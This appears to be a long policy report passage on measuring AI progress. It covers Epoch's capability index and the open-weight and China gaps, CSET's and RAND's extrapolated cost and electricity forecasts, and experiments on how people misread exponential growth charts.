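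The gap also differs between fields. Epoch calculates a separate index for cybersecurity, using only cyber benchmarks. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on this index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160 points. It scored between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April, so it was six to seven months behind the leading closed models, which had by then reached 171. Epoch advises caution because some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests.

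The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar result with its own evaluations, estimating the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Because the two sets of tests give overlapping ranges, "about half a year" is a reasonable planning assumption. If a closed model can break into a certain kind of network today, defenders should expect a downloadable model that can do the same by next summer, or sooner.

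The open models can do harm even though they lag by half a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

To compare the United States and China, Epoch AI used a simpler rule and treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point. It found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind US models since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

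Epoch also found that open-weight models were three months behind on average between January 2023 and October 2025. This seems to conflict with the figure for Chinese models, since nearly all the leading ones are open-weight. Part of the difference comes from American open models, such as Meta's Llama series, which were ahead of the Chinese ones early in the period. The open-weight estimate also uses a more lenient rule for catching up, which probably explains much of the rest.

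New models arrive at irregular intervals, which makes any gap in months uncertain. In scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the proposed solution is to fit smooth lines to both countries' progress, because comparing a model with the next frontier model above it makes the gap too short and comparing it with the next one below makes it too long. Epoch AI published scores in September 2026 that allow a test of this. The highest-scoring Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16 with 157.3 points:

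| Point of comparison | Date | Gap at Kimi K3's release |
|---|---|---|
| Next frontier model above (GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6) | March 5 | 4.4 months |
| Trend line for the frontier reaches 157.3 | About February 10 | 5.1 months |
| Next frontier model below (GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2) | February 5 | 5.3 months |

The three methods agree fairly well here, but Epoch's one-point rule can be sensitive to small score differences. Kimi K3 scored 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, so the rule gives a gap of 4.4 months. If it had scored a quarter of a point higher, it would have counted as equal to GPT-5.4 Pro, and the gap would have been less than three months, measured from the release of GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23. A quarter of a point is small compared with Kimi K3's 90% interval, which is five points wide. Averaging over many months smooths out such jumps, so "about seven months on average" is a much safer statement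 than any claim about a new release.

The U.S. government also tests AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, CAISI judged that the model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI named publicly released models that did better, including Claude Opus 4.8. The assessment also charts the success rates of GLM-5.2 and other models side by side in mathematics, software engineering and science.

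This is a direct comparison, unlike the White House economists' count of models. CAISI's error bars show only one standard error, though, which is about half as far in each direction as the 95% intervals that METR uses, so two models whose bars just fail to touch may not really differ. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the controls on chip exports to China, so a foreign government might want a second source. Epoch's index also puts GLM-5.2 behind the American frontier, by about seven months under the one-point rule when the model came out in June 2026.

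### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The index spans several generations of tests, so Epoch could use it to check whether AI is improving faster than before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Epoch found that two lines meeting at a break fit the scores of record-setting models better than a single straight line did.

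The direction of the change is much more certain than its size or date. The dataset has 149 models, but the trend depends on only the 17 that set a record. Epoch's 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. Epoch did not test whether progress accelerated gradually. The claim that AI progress has been faster since around 2024 is therefore well supported, but saying it nearly doubled in April 2024 is more precise than the evidence justifies.

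Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined more possibilities, fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and checking how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best, with a sudden jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. The jump may explain why the first analysis put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model appeared. Two lines that have to meet can't reproduce a jump, so the fit has to start the steeper line early.

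WeirdML was the only measure that showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained for those conditions as heavily. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

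Several accelerating curves fitted the data almost as well as the two lines, but they predict very different future scores because some keep getting steeper. In September 2026 Epoch published an update that fitted a straight line rising 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. Extending the reasoning-model line to late October gave a predicted top score of about 167, with a range from 164 to 173. The actual top score was 169. This supports the straight line, but a two-month forecast with such a wide range could not have ruled out the steeper curves.

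The ratio of the two slopes is more meaningful than the slopes themselves, since a point is an arbitrary unit. A minister told that AI gains 14 points a year would not know how much progress that represents. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so 14 points would be nearly three doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. That is close to METR's own estimate for models since 2023, partly because the conversion comes from comparing the same models on both measures.

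### Reviews of other benchmarks

Epoch has begun to review other organizations' benchmarks and label them "Verified" or "Flawed". In October 2026 it added one Verified and three Flawed verdicts, and could not judge four more benchmarks because too little information about them had been disclosed. Eight benchmarks are too few to show how common faults are, especially since Epoch chose which ones to examine. But officials have lacked a quick way to check a test before quoting a score from it, and the reviews give them one. A benchmark that Epoch could not judge deserves nearly as much caution as a flawed one, because outsiders can't tell whether its answers are right.

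Epoch is not neutral here, because it makes its own benchmarks and sells evaluations to developers. Its audit of FrontierMath counts in its favor, since it published an error rate eight times its original estimate. The audit also shows the limits of any such label, because for well over a year a reviewer could reasonably have relied on mathematicians' peer review of the problems and called the test sound.

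## Forecasts of cost and electricity by CSET and RAND

CSET and RAND each extended a growth trend in AI several years ahead and expressed the result in dollars or gigawatts. Officials already know what a billion dollars or a nuclear reactor is, so these figures need less explanation than a benchmark score. CSET made its projection in 2022 to argue that a trend was about to break, and RAND made its own in 2025 to estimate how much electricity AI would need if a trend continued. The arithmetic is much the same, but a hurried reader would expect too little growth after reading CSET's report and too much after reading RAND's.

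### When training would cost more than US GDP

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, the CSET report, started from a trend that OpenAI had found in 2018. Since 2012 the training compute of the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months, which is about 11.5-fold growth a year. Lohn and Musser priced this growth at Google's cloud rates, at which one petaFLOPS-day cost about $450. A petaFLOPS-day is what a computer gets through in a day at 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. At the end of 2021 the trend line stood at just over a million petaFLOPS-days, so a model on the line would have cost about $450 million. After t more months the cost would be

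$450 million × 2^(t/3.4)

If US GDP grew 3% a year from its 2019 level, it would be about $26 trillion in mid-2026, or 58,000 times $450 million. Growth by that factor takes 15.8 doublings, or 54 months, which leads to June 2026, the date in the report.

Cheaper computing barely changes the date. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 48 months, the cost still doubles every 1/(1/3.4 − 1/48), or 3.7, months. The starting point and the growth rate matter more:

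| Assumption | Largest model costs more than US GDP |
|---|---|
| Constant prices | June 2026 |
| Compute per dollar doubles every four years | November 2026 |
| Compute per dollar doubles every two years | May 2027 |
| Constant prices, starting from GPT-3's actual compute | Early 2027 |
| The same, but training compute doubles every six months | 2032 |

Lohn and Musser calculated the three dates that start from the trend line, and their formula also gives the two that start from GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, when the trend line was already at 20,000. Lohn and Musser took this gap as a sign that the slowdown might have begun. The six-month doubling time comes from Epoch AI, which measured it in 2022 for the same era. The most fragile part of the calculation was therefore the 3.4-month doubling time, which Lohn and Musser used for all three of their dates.

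They also identified two physical limits, one of which was the supply of chips. They estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year and lasted three years. By December 2025, a model on the trend line would have needed all of those chips running continuously for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed that date only to December 2026.

The other limit was engineering. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, so developers have to split them across many chips, and passing results between those chips causes congestion. Megatron-Turing, a large language model from 2021, ran on 4,480 chips, and some experts doubted that developers could split such models across many more. Developers overcame this limit the fastest. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had the computing power of about 200,000 H100s.

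### What happened to training costs

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, less than half the earlier pace. In July 2025, a model on the old trend line would have needed almost a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4, released that month, and would have cost $2.5 trillion. In June 2026, the trend line passed 5 × 10^30 FLOP, while Anthropic trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

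Even with slower growth, Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, training it would have cost about $700 million, compared with the $4.6 million that Lohn and Musser considered a realistic price for GPT-3. Spending therefore rose about 150-fold, while the price of computing fell about tenfold, faster than in Lohn and Musser's most optimistic case.

Lohn and Musser also judged that nobody was likely to spend as much on one model in the near term as physicists had spent finding the Higgs boson, about $13 billion. That forecast has held up for single training runs, but it would be a poor guide to a company's total spending. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

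The report's estimate for the next generation was also good. It estimated that training a hypothetical GPT-4, a hundred times the size of GPT-3, would take 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. That much compute is 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice Epoch's later estimate for the real GPT-4, which OpenAI released 14 months after the report.

### A slowdown in compute is not a slowdown in AI

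Lohn and Musser write that AI progress "will not grind to a halt" and that the growth in compute will probably slow rather than end abruptly. Both statements come late in the report, and the executive summary contains only the weaker claim that progress is "still possible". Someone who read only the title question, how much longer computing power can drive AI progress, could easily conclude that AI was about to stall.

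CSET also summarizes the report in one paragraph on its website, where it calls the trend line unsustainable and concludes that the next decade of AI "can't rely exclusively" on more computing power. The word "exclusively" makes the sentence correct, but a busy official may not notice it. ChatGPT came out ten months after the report. By Epoch's index, AI has improved faster since 2024 than before, even though compute was growing more slowly than in the 2010s.

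Lohn and Musser based their policy advice on the expected slowdown. They urged governments to attract and train researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power, to teach scientists to use compute efficiently, and to give outsiders access to the largest models. Much of this would be sensible at any growth rate. They were also right that better algorithms would become more important, as Jared Kaplan's account of Anthropic's recent models confirms. But they thought efficiency gains were unlikely to make up for slower growth in compute, and expected researchers to turn from ever-larger general models to specific applications. A government that had invested in talent and neglected chips would have been at a disadvantage in 2025.

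CSET has kept to the more moderate version of the argument. On a later event page, it cites its survey of more than 400 AI researchers as evidence that compute is not an all-purpose policy tool. CSET's 2026 Senate testimony dealt with distillation, which depends less on computing power.

### RAND's forecast for 2027 and 2030

RAND researchers Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim published *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* in early 2025. According to the key findings reprinted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, AI data centers worldwide could need 68 gigawatts (GW) by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. All data centers worldwide had a total capacity of 88 GW in 2022.

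The main input was the supply of AI chips, which the researchers assumed would keep growing exponentially. They estimated about 21 GW for 2025, so reaching 327 GW in 2030 requires growth of 73% a year, or a doubling every 15 months. The result is very sensitive to that rate. Growth of 50% a year would give about 160 GW in 2030, and 30% would give 78 GW.

RAND separately forecast that the largest single training run could need up to 1 GW in one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, "if current training compute scaling trends persist". Developers could also spread a run over several sites. Power grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more work per watt and developers train for longer. Epoch AI found that training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year, but the power used by the largest runs had grown only 2.2-fold a year. RAND's two figures imply that power will grow 2.8-fold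 a year.

The 327 GW figure is an estimate of how much power AI would demand, not a forecast of how much capacity will be built. RAND also reports that grid connections take four to seven years in parts of Virginia and that permitting delays could push American companies to build abroad. If those obstacles persist, AI data centers may never get the power they would otherwise use.

Applying CSET's 2022 test to RAND's trend shows that the trend has to slow by the early 2030s. If it continued for just two years beyond 2030, AI data centers would need about 980 GW. Even at half of that capacity on average, they would use slightly more electricity than the whole United States used in 2024. The test does not show that the trend will slow before 2030. Readers are more likely to mistake RAND's 327 GW for a prediction than CSET's training run costing $26 trillion, because 327 GW is just plausible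 enough.

### How the condition disappeared

RAND's own newsletter item, *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), was the first to leave out the condition that the growth in chip supply continues, though it gave all the main figures and kept the word "could". The technology site TweakTown kept the condition in its article but dropped it from the summary at the top, which called the figures "predictions". The headline also changed 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025 into a requirement of 10 GW "by 2025".

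The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, repeated RAND's forecast in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. It wrote that AI data centers may need 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030, "driven by continued exponential growth" in chip supply and training demands. The wording is close to RAND's, but it presents continued exponential growth as the cause of the demand rather than as a condition of the forecast. A reader will assume that the growth is a fact and that only its consequences are uncertain.

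The ITU also compared these figures to the power capacity of a large state such as California. RAND had made that comparison for the 68 GW, since California had 86 GW of capacity in 2022, but the 2030 forecast is nearly four times that capacity. Comparisons with states and reactors help people grasp a quantity, but they need to be checked as carefully as the number itself.

Advocates with opposite aims have used RAND's forecast. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play* (2026) lists it among projections "even higher" than an estimate that data centers could use up to 12% of US electricity by 2028, although the RAND study's headline figures are for worldwide capacity, not US consumption. The reference also lists two of the three RAND researchers by their first names. The America First Policy Institute, which wants much more power generation and warns against a "scarcity mindset",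 appears to cite the same study.

Congress has relied more on other sources. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), the Congressional Research Service's guide for legislators, bases its account of future demand mainly on work by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), and that account does not mention RAND's forecast. All three RAND researchers addressed the White House more directly, joining two colleagues in a March 2025 comment on the planned AI Action Plan. *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues, 2025) set out priorities for expanding energy capacity.

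### Forecasts and capacity in 2026

Later forecasts mostly cover the United States and all kinds of data centers, so none of them is a direct test of RAND's.

| Forecast | What it covers | Figure for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, early 2025 | AI data centers worldwide | 327 GW |
| S&P Global, May 2026 | Grid power for US data centers, including cryptocurrency mining | 183 GW |
| Berkeley Lab, June 2026 | Grid connections of all US data centers, without cryptocurrency | 148 GW |

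The Berkeley Lab figure comes from *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), which the Department of Energy funded. If the United States hosted half of the AI capacity in RAND's forecast, AI alone would account for 164 GW, more than Berkeley Lab expects for all American data centers combined. If it hosted three-quarters, its share in Epoch's incomplete data, AI would account for 245 GW, which is well above S&P's forecast too. IFP, a Washington think tank, gives a lower worldwide figure than RAND, forecasting that AI data centers will add more than 130 GW by 2030. RAND's forecast for 2030 is therefore probably too high, though the newer forecasts are changing quickly.

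S&P Global (2026) estimated that the grid supplied American data centers with 64.4 GW of power at the end of 2025, up 25% in a year. Six months earlier, its analysts had expected 58 GW. They also raised their forecast for 2030 from 117 to 183 GW. If capacity grows by the same percentage each year to reach that level, it will be about 79 GW at the end of 2026.

Other evidence suggests that construction is falling behind plans. Lawson and colleagues cite a May 2026 Goldman Sachs forecast that only 50 to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years would open on time. They also report that grid operators in many regions lowered their summer 2026 forecasts because large customers were connecting more slowly than planned. Peak demand was still on course to rise by 11 GW in a year, largely because of data centers. An official could correctly use these facts to argue either that forecasts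 are inflated or that growth is extraordinary.

London Economics International (2025), in a study for an environmental group, proposed a check that any ministry could copy. Its analysts added up regional forecasts of data center demand, calculated how many AI chips that much electricity would power, and compared the number with what the world's factories could make. The analysts concluded that the forecasts tend to be too high, according to Lawson and colleagues. This check catches double counting, which is common because a developer may ask several utilities to power the same project.

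The forecasts for single training runs are similar, but they are not fully independent. Epoch expects the largest run in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW, and EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) also uses this range. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated the yearly doubling of supercomputers' power needs and got 9 GW, close to RAND's 8 GW. However, Konstantin Pilz led both the 9 GW study and the RAND study, and all the forecasts extend much the same past trend.

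Kaplan's disclosure puts that trend in doubt. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days needs about 32,000 H100s, which draw 45 MW in total, assuming 1.4 kW each including cooling. RAND's 8 GW is almost 180 times as much. Its figure of 1 GW for 2028 is easier to believe. The 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP that Vladimir Nesov expects for Anthropic's next big model would take roughly 670 MW on the same chips, and less on newer ones.

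### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and dollars

Gigawatts (GW) measure how much power a site can draw at one moment, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure how much energy it uses over time. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh. Berkeley Lab's central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, which is 74 GW on average. Data centers use only about half of the grid capacity they request, because they keep spare equipment and allow for maintenance, so Smith and colleagues double the average to get 148 GW. The same forecast can therefore be reported as 74 GW of average use or 148 GW of requested grid capacity.

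Energy use can also change while capacity stays the same. In one Berkeley Lab scenario, chips that answer users' requests run harder and idle less efficiently, which raises consumption to 782 TWh with the same equipment and the same 148 GW of capacity. A utility planning a connection needs the figure in gigawatts, while someone estimating emissions or fuel needs the one in terawatt-hours.

Percentages can also hide differences between forecasts. Lawson and colleagues report that data centers could use 9.5 to 15.3% of US electricity in 2030 according to Berkeley Lab, and 9 to 17% according to EPRI. The low ends are almost identical as percentages, but they equal 521 TWh for Berkeley Lab and about 380 TWh for EPRI because the two studies assume very different national electricity totals.

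Dollar figures are hard to compare over time because prices change. In the market data that Berkeley Lab buys, expected revenue from AI chips rose sharply between mid-2025 and December 2025, but the recent forecasts of the number of chips were far below those in the lab's previous report. Buyers were paying more for fewer, more powerful chips. An official who saw only the revenue forecast would expect far more hardware than the factories will ship.

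Figures in gigawatts or dollars, even when correct, measure what goes into AI rather than what it can do. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a gigawatt of training in 2026 achieves as much as six gigawatts would have with 2025 methods, not counting any improvement in chips. Much of the power also goes to running models for customers, so a doubling of electricity use could mean better models, more users or longer answers. These figures are suited to planning power lines, budgets and subsidies, but they are weak evidence about when AI will reach a particular ability.

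### How briefs for legislators handle uncertainty

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) explains that overestimating growth can leave ratepayers paying for unneeded power plants, while underestimating it raises the risk of blackouts. Legislators therefore need a forecast's range at least as much as its central estimate.

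A summary can leave out part of a forecast's range even when the full document includes it. At a House hearing in April 2025, former deputy energy secretary David Turk cited Berkeley Lab's 2024 report as the "most rigorous, bottom-up estimate". His full written testimony gives data centers' share of US electricity in 2028 as 6.7 to 12% (Turk, 2025). The one-page summary at the front omits the lower figure and says that the share could reach "as high as 12%".

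RAND has become more careful in its briefs since its 2025 forecast, partly because it now examines what the country could supply rather than extrapolating demand. *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compares possible locations, and *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* looks at shortages of electrical equipment.

RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI*, a short brief from June 2026, estimates that federal reforms could unlock 92 to 297 GW by 2030. In the same paragraph as this total, it warns readers to treat its estimates as "ranges rather than precise forecasts". This is a clear improvement on the 2025 newsletter, and the wide range makes the warning hard to miss.

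RAND's total is less reliable than it looks. RAND added the low estimates for four groups of reforms (16, 65, 0 and 11 GW) to get 92 GW, and the high estimates (54, 130, 7 and 106 GW) to get 297 GW. The total would reach these extremes only if all four groups did badly or all did well. If they varied independently, the likely range would be closer to 135 to 255 GW. RAND argues that the reforms depend on one another, which is a reason for a wider range but also makes simply adding the estimates questionable. The 106 GW also includes backup generators that would run mainly in emergencies, so it isn't equivalent to 106 GW of new power plants.

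Berkeley Lab combined extremes in the same way to get its range of 521 to 843 TWh. But Smith and colleagues call the result a "stress test" and say that all the factors are unlikely to reach their extremes together. They also publish a central estimate and four scenarios that each change one assumption, so a legislator can see which assumption matters most. Running chips harder adds 20% to consumption, while cutting the number of chips by 15% lowers it by 11%.

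RAND's brief also gives no figure for demand, so legislators cannot tell whether its low estimate of 92 GW would be enough. Berkeley Lab's central forecast implies about 104 GW of new grid connections between 2024 and 2030, most of which the low estimate would cover. If half of the growth in RAND's 2025 forecast took place in the United States, AI alone would need about 153 GW more, which is well above the low estimate but within the brief's range.

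## Experiments on how people read growth charts

Most people badly underestimate exponential growth, though researchers who publish a growth trend usually assume that readers will grasp how fast it is. Psychologists have studied this error, called exponential growth bias, since the 1970s, first with invented numbers and later with the COVID-19 pandemic. The size of the error depends on the wording of the figure, the axis of the chart and the question the reader is trying to answer.

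### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar, of a Dutch institute for perception research, and S. D. Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), summarize the result in a formula. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were

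α × e^(βb)

where α is usually close to 1 and β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account. Someone with perfect intuition would have a β of 1. For most people it was about 0.20 when they saw a list of numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph.

One of the paper's examples is an index that runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 from 1971 to 1975 and would reach 22,026 in 1980 if the growth continued. With α at 1, a person with a β of 0.20 would predict about 400, and one with a β of 0.04 about 180. Wagenaar and Timmers found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978) that a longer record doesn't improve predictions.

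People judge falling series much more accurately than rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students in Utrecht shrinking numbers, like square miles per person rather than population. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students gave roughly correct answers. The improvement was smaller for graphs. AI researchers could use this, because some of their trends can be presented as either rising or falling. For example, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls as methods improve.

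The same bias appeared with real data during the pandemic. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth, by 45.7% on average. In a second study, a three-sentence reminder about the bias reduced it. In a third, people who estimated the next 15 days in three-day steps arrived at a total 173% higher than people who guessed the total directly. Both interventions also increased support for social distancing.

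Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, found a similarly strong bias among German students in November 2020, after months of news about exponential growth. A simple explanation also reduced the bias in this study, although other researchers' attempts to correct it through teaching have had mixed results.

Changing the wording may be easier than teaching. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 students at Swiss universities the same scenario in four versions. A country has 974 cases, and the number grows by 26% a day or, equivalently, doubles every three days, depending on the version. The students had to answer without a calculator.

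| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Students who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

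The correct answer to the first two questions requires ten doublings. The median answer allowed for about four among students who heard a growth rate and eight among those who heard a doubling time. Students who knew about the bias still showed it.

Questions about time were much easier, perhaps partly because they already contained the number one million and because plausible answers in days span a narrower range than plausible answers in cases. METR and Epoch already report doubling times, which is the better choice on this evidence. METR's forecast of when AI will handle month-long tasks is in the form people seem to understand best.

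### Linear and logarithmic axes

Newspapers plotted COVID-19 deaths on both linear and logarithmic axes, which led researchers to test how the choice affects readers. For *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed 2,074 American adults a chart of US deaths up to April 18, 2020. About half saw a linear axis and the rest a logarithmic one. The researchers asked them whether deaths had increased more between March 31 and April 6 or between April 6 and April 12.

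*The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reports that 84% of people shown a linear chart answered correctly, compared with 41% of those shown a logarithmic one. Both groups were about equally confident. On a similar question about an invented infection, where nobody could rely on the news, the published regression coefficients imply 92% correct for the linear group and 10% for the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group probably did worse because readers compared the heights of two steps on the chart, and on a logarithmic axis a later step can be shorter even though it represents more deaths.

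Participants also predicted the number of deaths a week ahead. The logarithmic group predicted 71,250 on average and the linear group 63,429, while the actual number was 54,256. Both groups guessed too high, whereas people usually guess too low. The epidemic had slowed by then. Deaths rose 39% that week, whereas cases had been doubling every three days in March.

Romano and colleagues are best known for also claiming that the axis changes which policies people support, but their evidence for this is much weaker. In a simple comparison of the two groups, the axis had no significant effect on support for closing businesses, the preferred reopening date, willingness to wear masks or support for a tax to pay for masks. The effects became significant only after they controlled for other variables, including how worried participants were and how well they understood the chart. The researchers measured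 worry and understanding after showing the chart, so the chart could have influenced both, and controlling for such variables can create a difference that randomization had ruled out. A Canadian experiment by Sevi and colleagues, which Romano and colleagues cite, found that the axis had no effect on support for confinement.

Logarithmic charts can also help readers compare trends, which these questions mostly did not test. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) tested 95 Lithuanian students with invented case numbers for three countries. When the students read a value off the chart, 86% were right with a linear axis and 42% with a logarithmic one. Many took the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic axis to be 500, although it stands for about 300. But when they predicted which of two countries a third would come to resemble,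 96% were right with the logarithmic axis and 60% with the linear one.

Their explanation is that each axis suits a different task, which accounts for much of the apparent conflict between studies. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) likewise found in tests of 521 people that a logarithmic axis reduced the underestimation of exponential trends. Romano and colleagues recommend linear charts as the default for the public. In reply to a reader, they acknowledged that people might do better with logarithmic charts on other questions, and that they had not tested the two charts side by side.

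### One series presented in three ways

Suppose an AI system's time horizon is one hour in January 2025 and doubles every four months. By January 2027 it has doubled six times, to 64 hours. If the trend continues, it will reach 512 hours by January 2028.

On a linear axis, all of 2025 fits into the bottom eighth of the chart, and the curve then rises steeply. Readers can easily see that the last four months added 32 hours, more than all the earlier growth combined. But they are likely to conclude that little happened in 2025 and that a breakthrough came in 2026, although the growth rate never changed. Someone who expects another 32 hours every four months will predict 160 hours for January 2028, less than a third of what the trend implies.

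On a logarithmic axis with labels at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the series is a straight line. Readers will correctly see a steady trend and may extend it well. But because the line rises equally in both years, many will think the horizon grew equally too, when it gained seven hours in 2025 and 56 in 2026. They may also misread values between the labels. The point for September 2026 is halfway between 10 and 100, which is 32 hours, but someone who reads the space between labels as linear will read 55. If that person extends the line perfectly to January 2028, they will read about 740 hours instead of 512.

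A sentence has no axis to misread, but its wording still matters. "The time horizon grows 19% a month" and "the time horizon doubles every four months" describe the same growth. If readers allow for the same share of the doublings as Schonger and Sele's median students did, they will predict very different horizons:

| What the reader has | Likely estimate for January 2028 |
|---|---|
| Linear chart, extended by the last step | 160 hours |
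| Logarithmic chart, extended correctly but read as linear | 740 hours |
| "Grows 19% a month" | 145 hours |
| "Doubles every four months" | 340 hours |
| Correct continuation of the trend | 512 hours |

These estimates are only illustrations, and real readers would differ widely. With a sentence such as "if the trend continues, the horizon will pass 500 hours around the end of 2027", readers don't have to do any arithmetic. The sentence also makes the prediction easier to believe, which is a disadvantage if the trend slows. Correcting exponential growth bias helps people understand what a trend implies, but it doesn't help them judge whether the trend will last. If the horizon grew by only 32 hours every four months, the naive reader of the linear chart would be right.

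### Whether a range lowers trust

Organizations may leave out uncertainty ranges for fear of seeming unreliable. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) investigated whether that fear is justified in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. According to *Paper Summary* by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, they found that stating uncertainty numerically makes people less confident in the number but does not make them lose trust in its source. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) describe a growing body of research with similar findings in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*.

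Readers should lose some confidence in a number when it is uncertain. An official who saw METR's very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, should trust the central estimate less. On this evidence, the White House and the Federal Reserve could have printed the intervals on their charts without much risk to their credibility.

Even a reader who trusts the source may quote only the end of the range that suits an argument. A range also covers the uncertainty of the measurement, so it won't stop anyone from underestimating growth.

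### How far the findings apply to officials and AI

None of these experiments specifically recruited officials or legislators. The participants were mostly students or members of the public who took part online. One search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment on how readers interpret AI progress charts, though it would have missed studies published elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart has convinced many people that AI is advancing exponentially, and presumably that investment in AI will bring future returns. That is plausible, but it is an impression rather than a test of what readers understood.

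Education alone probably doesn't protect officials from misreading growth charts. In Vilnius, computer science students did no better than language students before a short lesson, although they learned more from it. Romano and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Menge and colleagues in which even professional ecologists had trouble with logarithmic axes. The review protocol *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that the bias occurs even among people with advanced training in mathematics. Mathematical knowledge still seems to help somewhat, since Ciccione and colleagues found that it reduced the error.

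Lammers and colleagues cite President Trump's early remarks on the pandemic as an example of exponential growth bias in a head of state. This is weak evidence, because politicians can have other reasons to play down a danger.

Officials also work under different conditions from the participants. Schonger and Sele asked students not to use calculators, and Timmers and Wagenaar allowed 30 seconds for each numerical problem. An official who has a week and an analyst's help can calculate the answer. The experiments are therefore a better guide to first impressions, in a hearing or a hurried briefing, than to a considered written assessment.

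The tendency to underestimate growth should carry over to AI, since it has appeared with abstract numbers, money and disease. The exact percentages probably won't carry over, because people in 2020 knew what a death was and had followed the news for weeks, whereas few officials have an intuitive sense of a time horizon or an Epoch Capabilities Index score. Some readers also misunderstand what METR's chart measures, for example by mistaking the time a task takes a human for the time the AI spends on it. That is a separate problem, and changing the axis won't fix it.

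### Where policymakers get their information

Many officials may never see the chart. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports on a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 people in and around the US federal government. In the survey, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which put AI level with traditional sources such as experts and web searches. About six in ten used AI at least once a day. The most common use was background research on policies and issues, at 42%.

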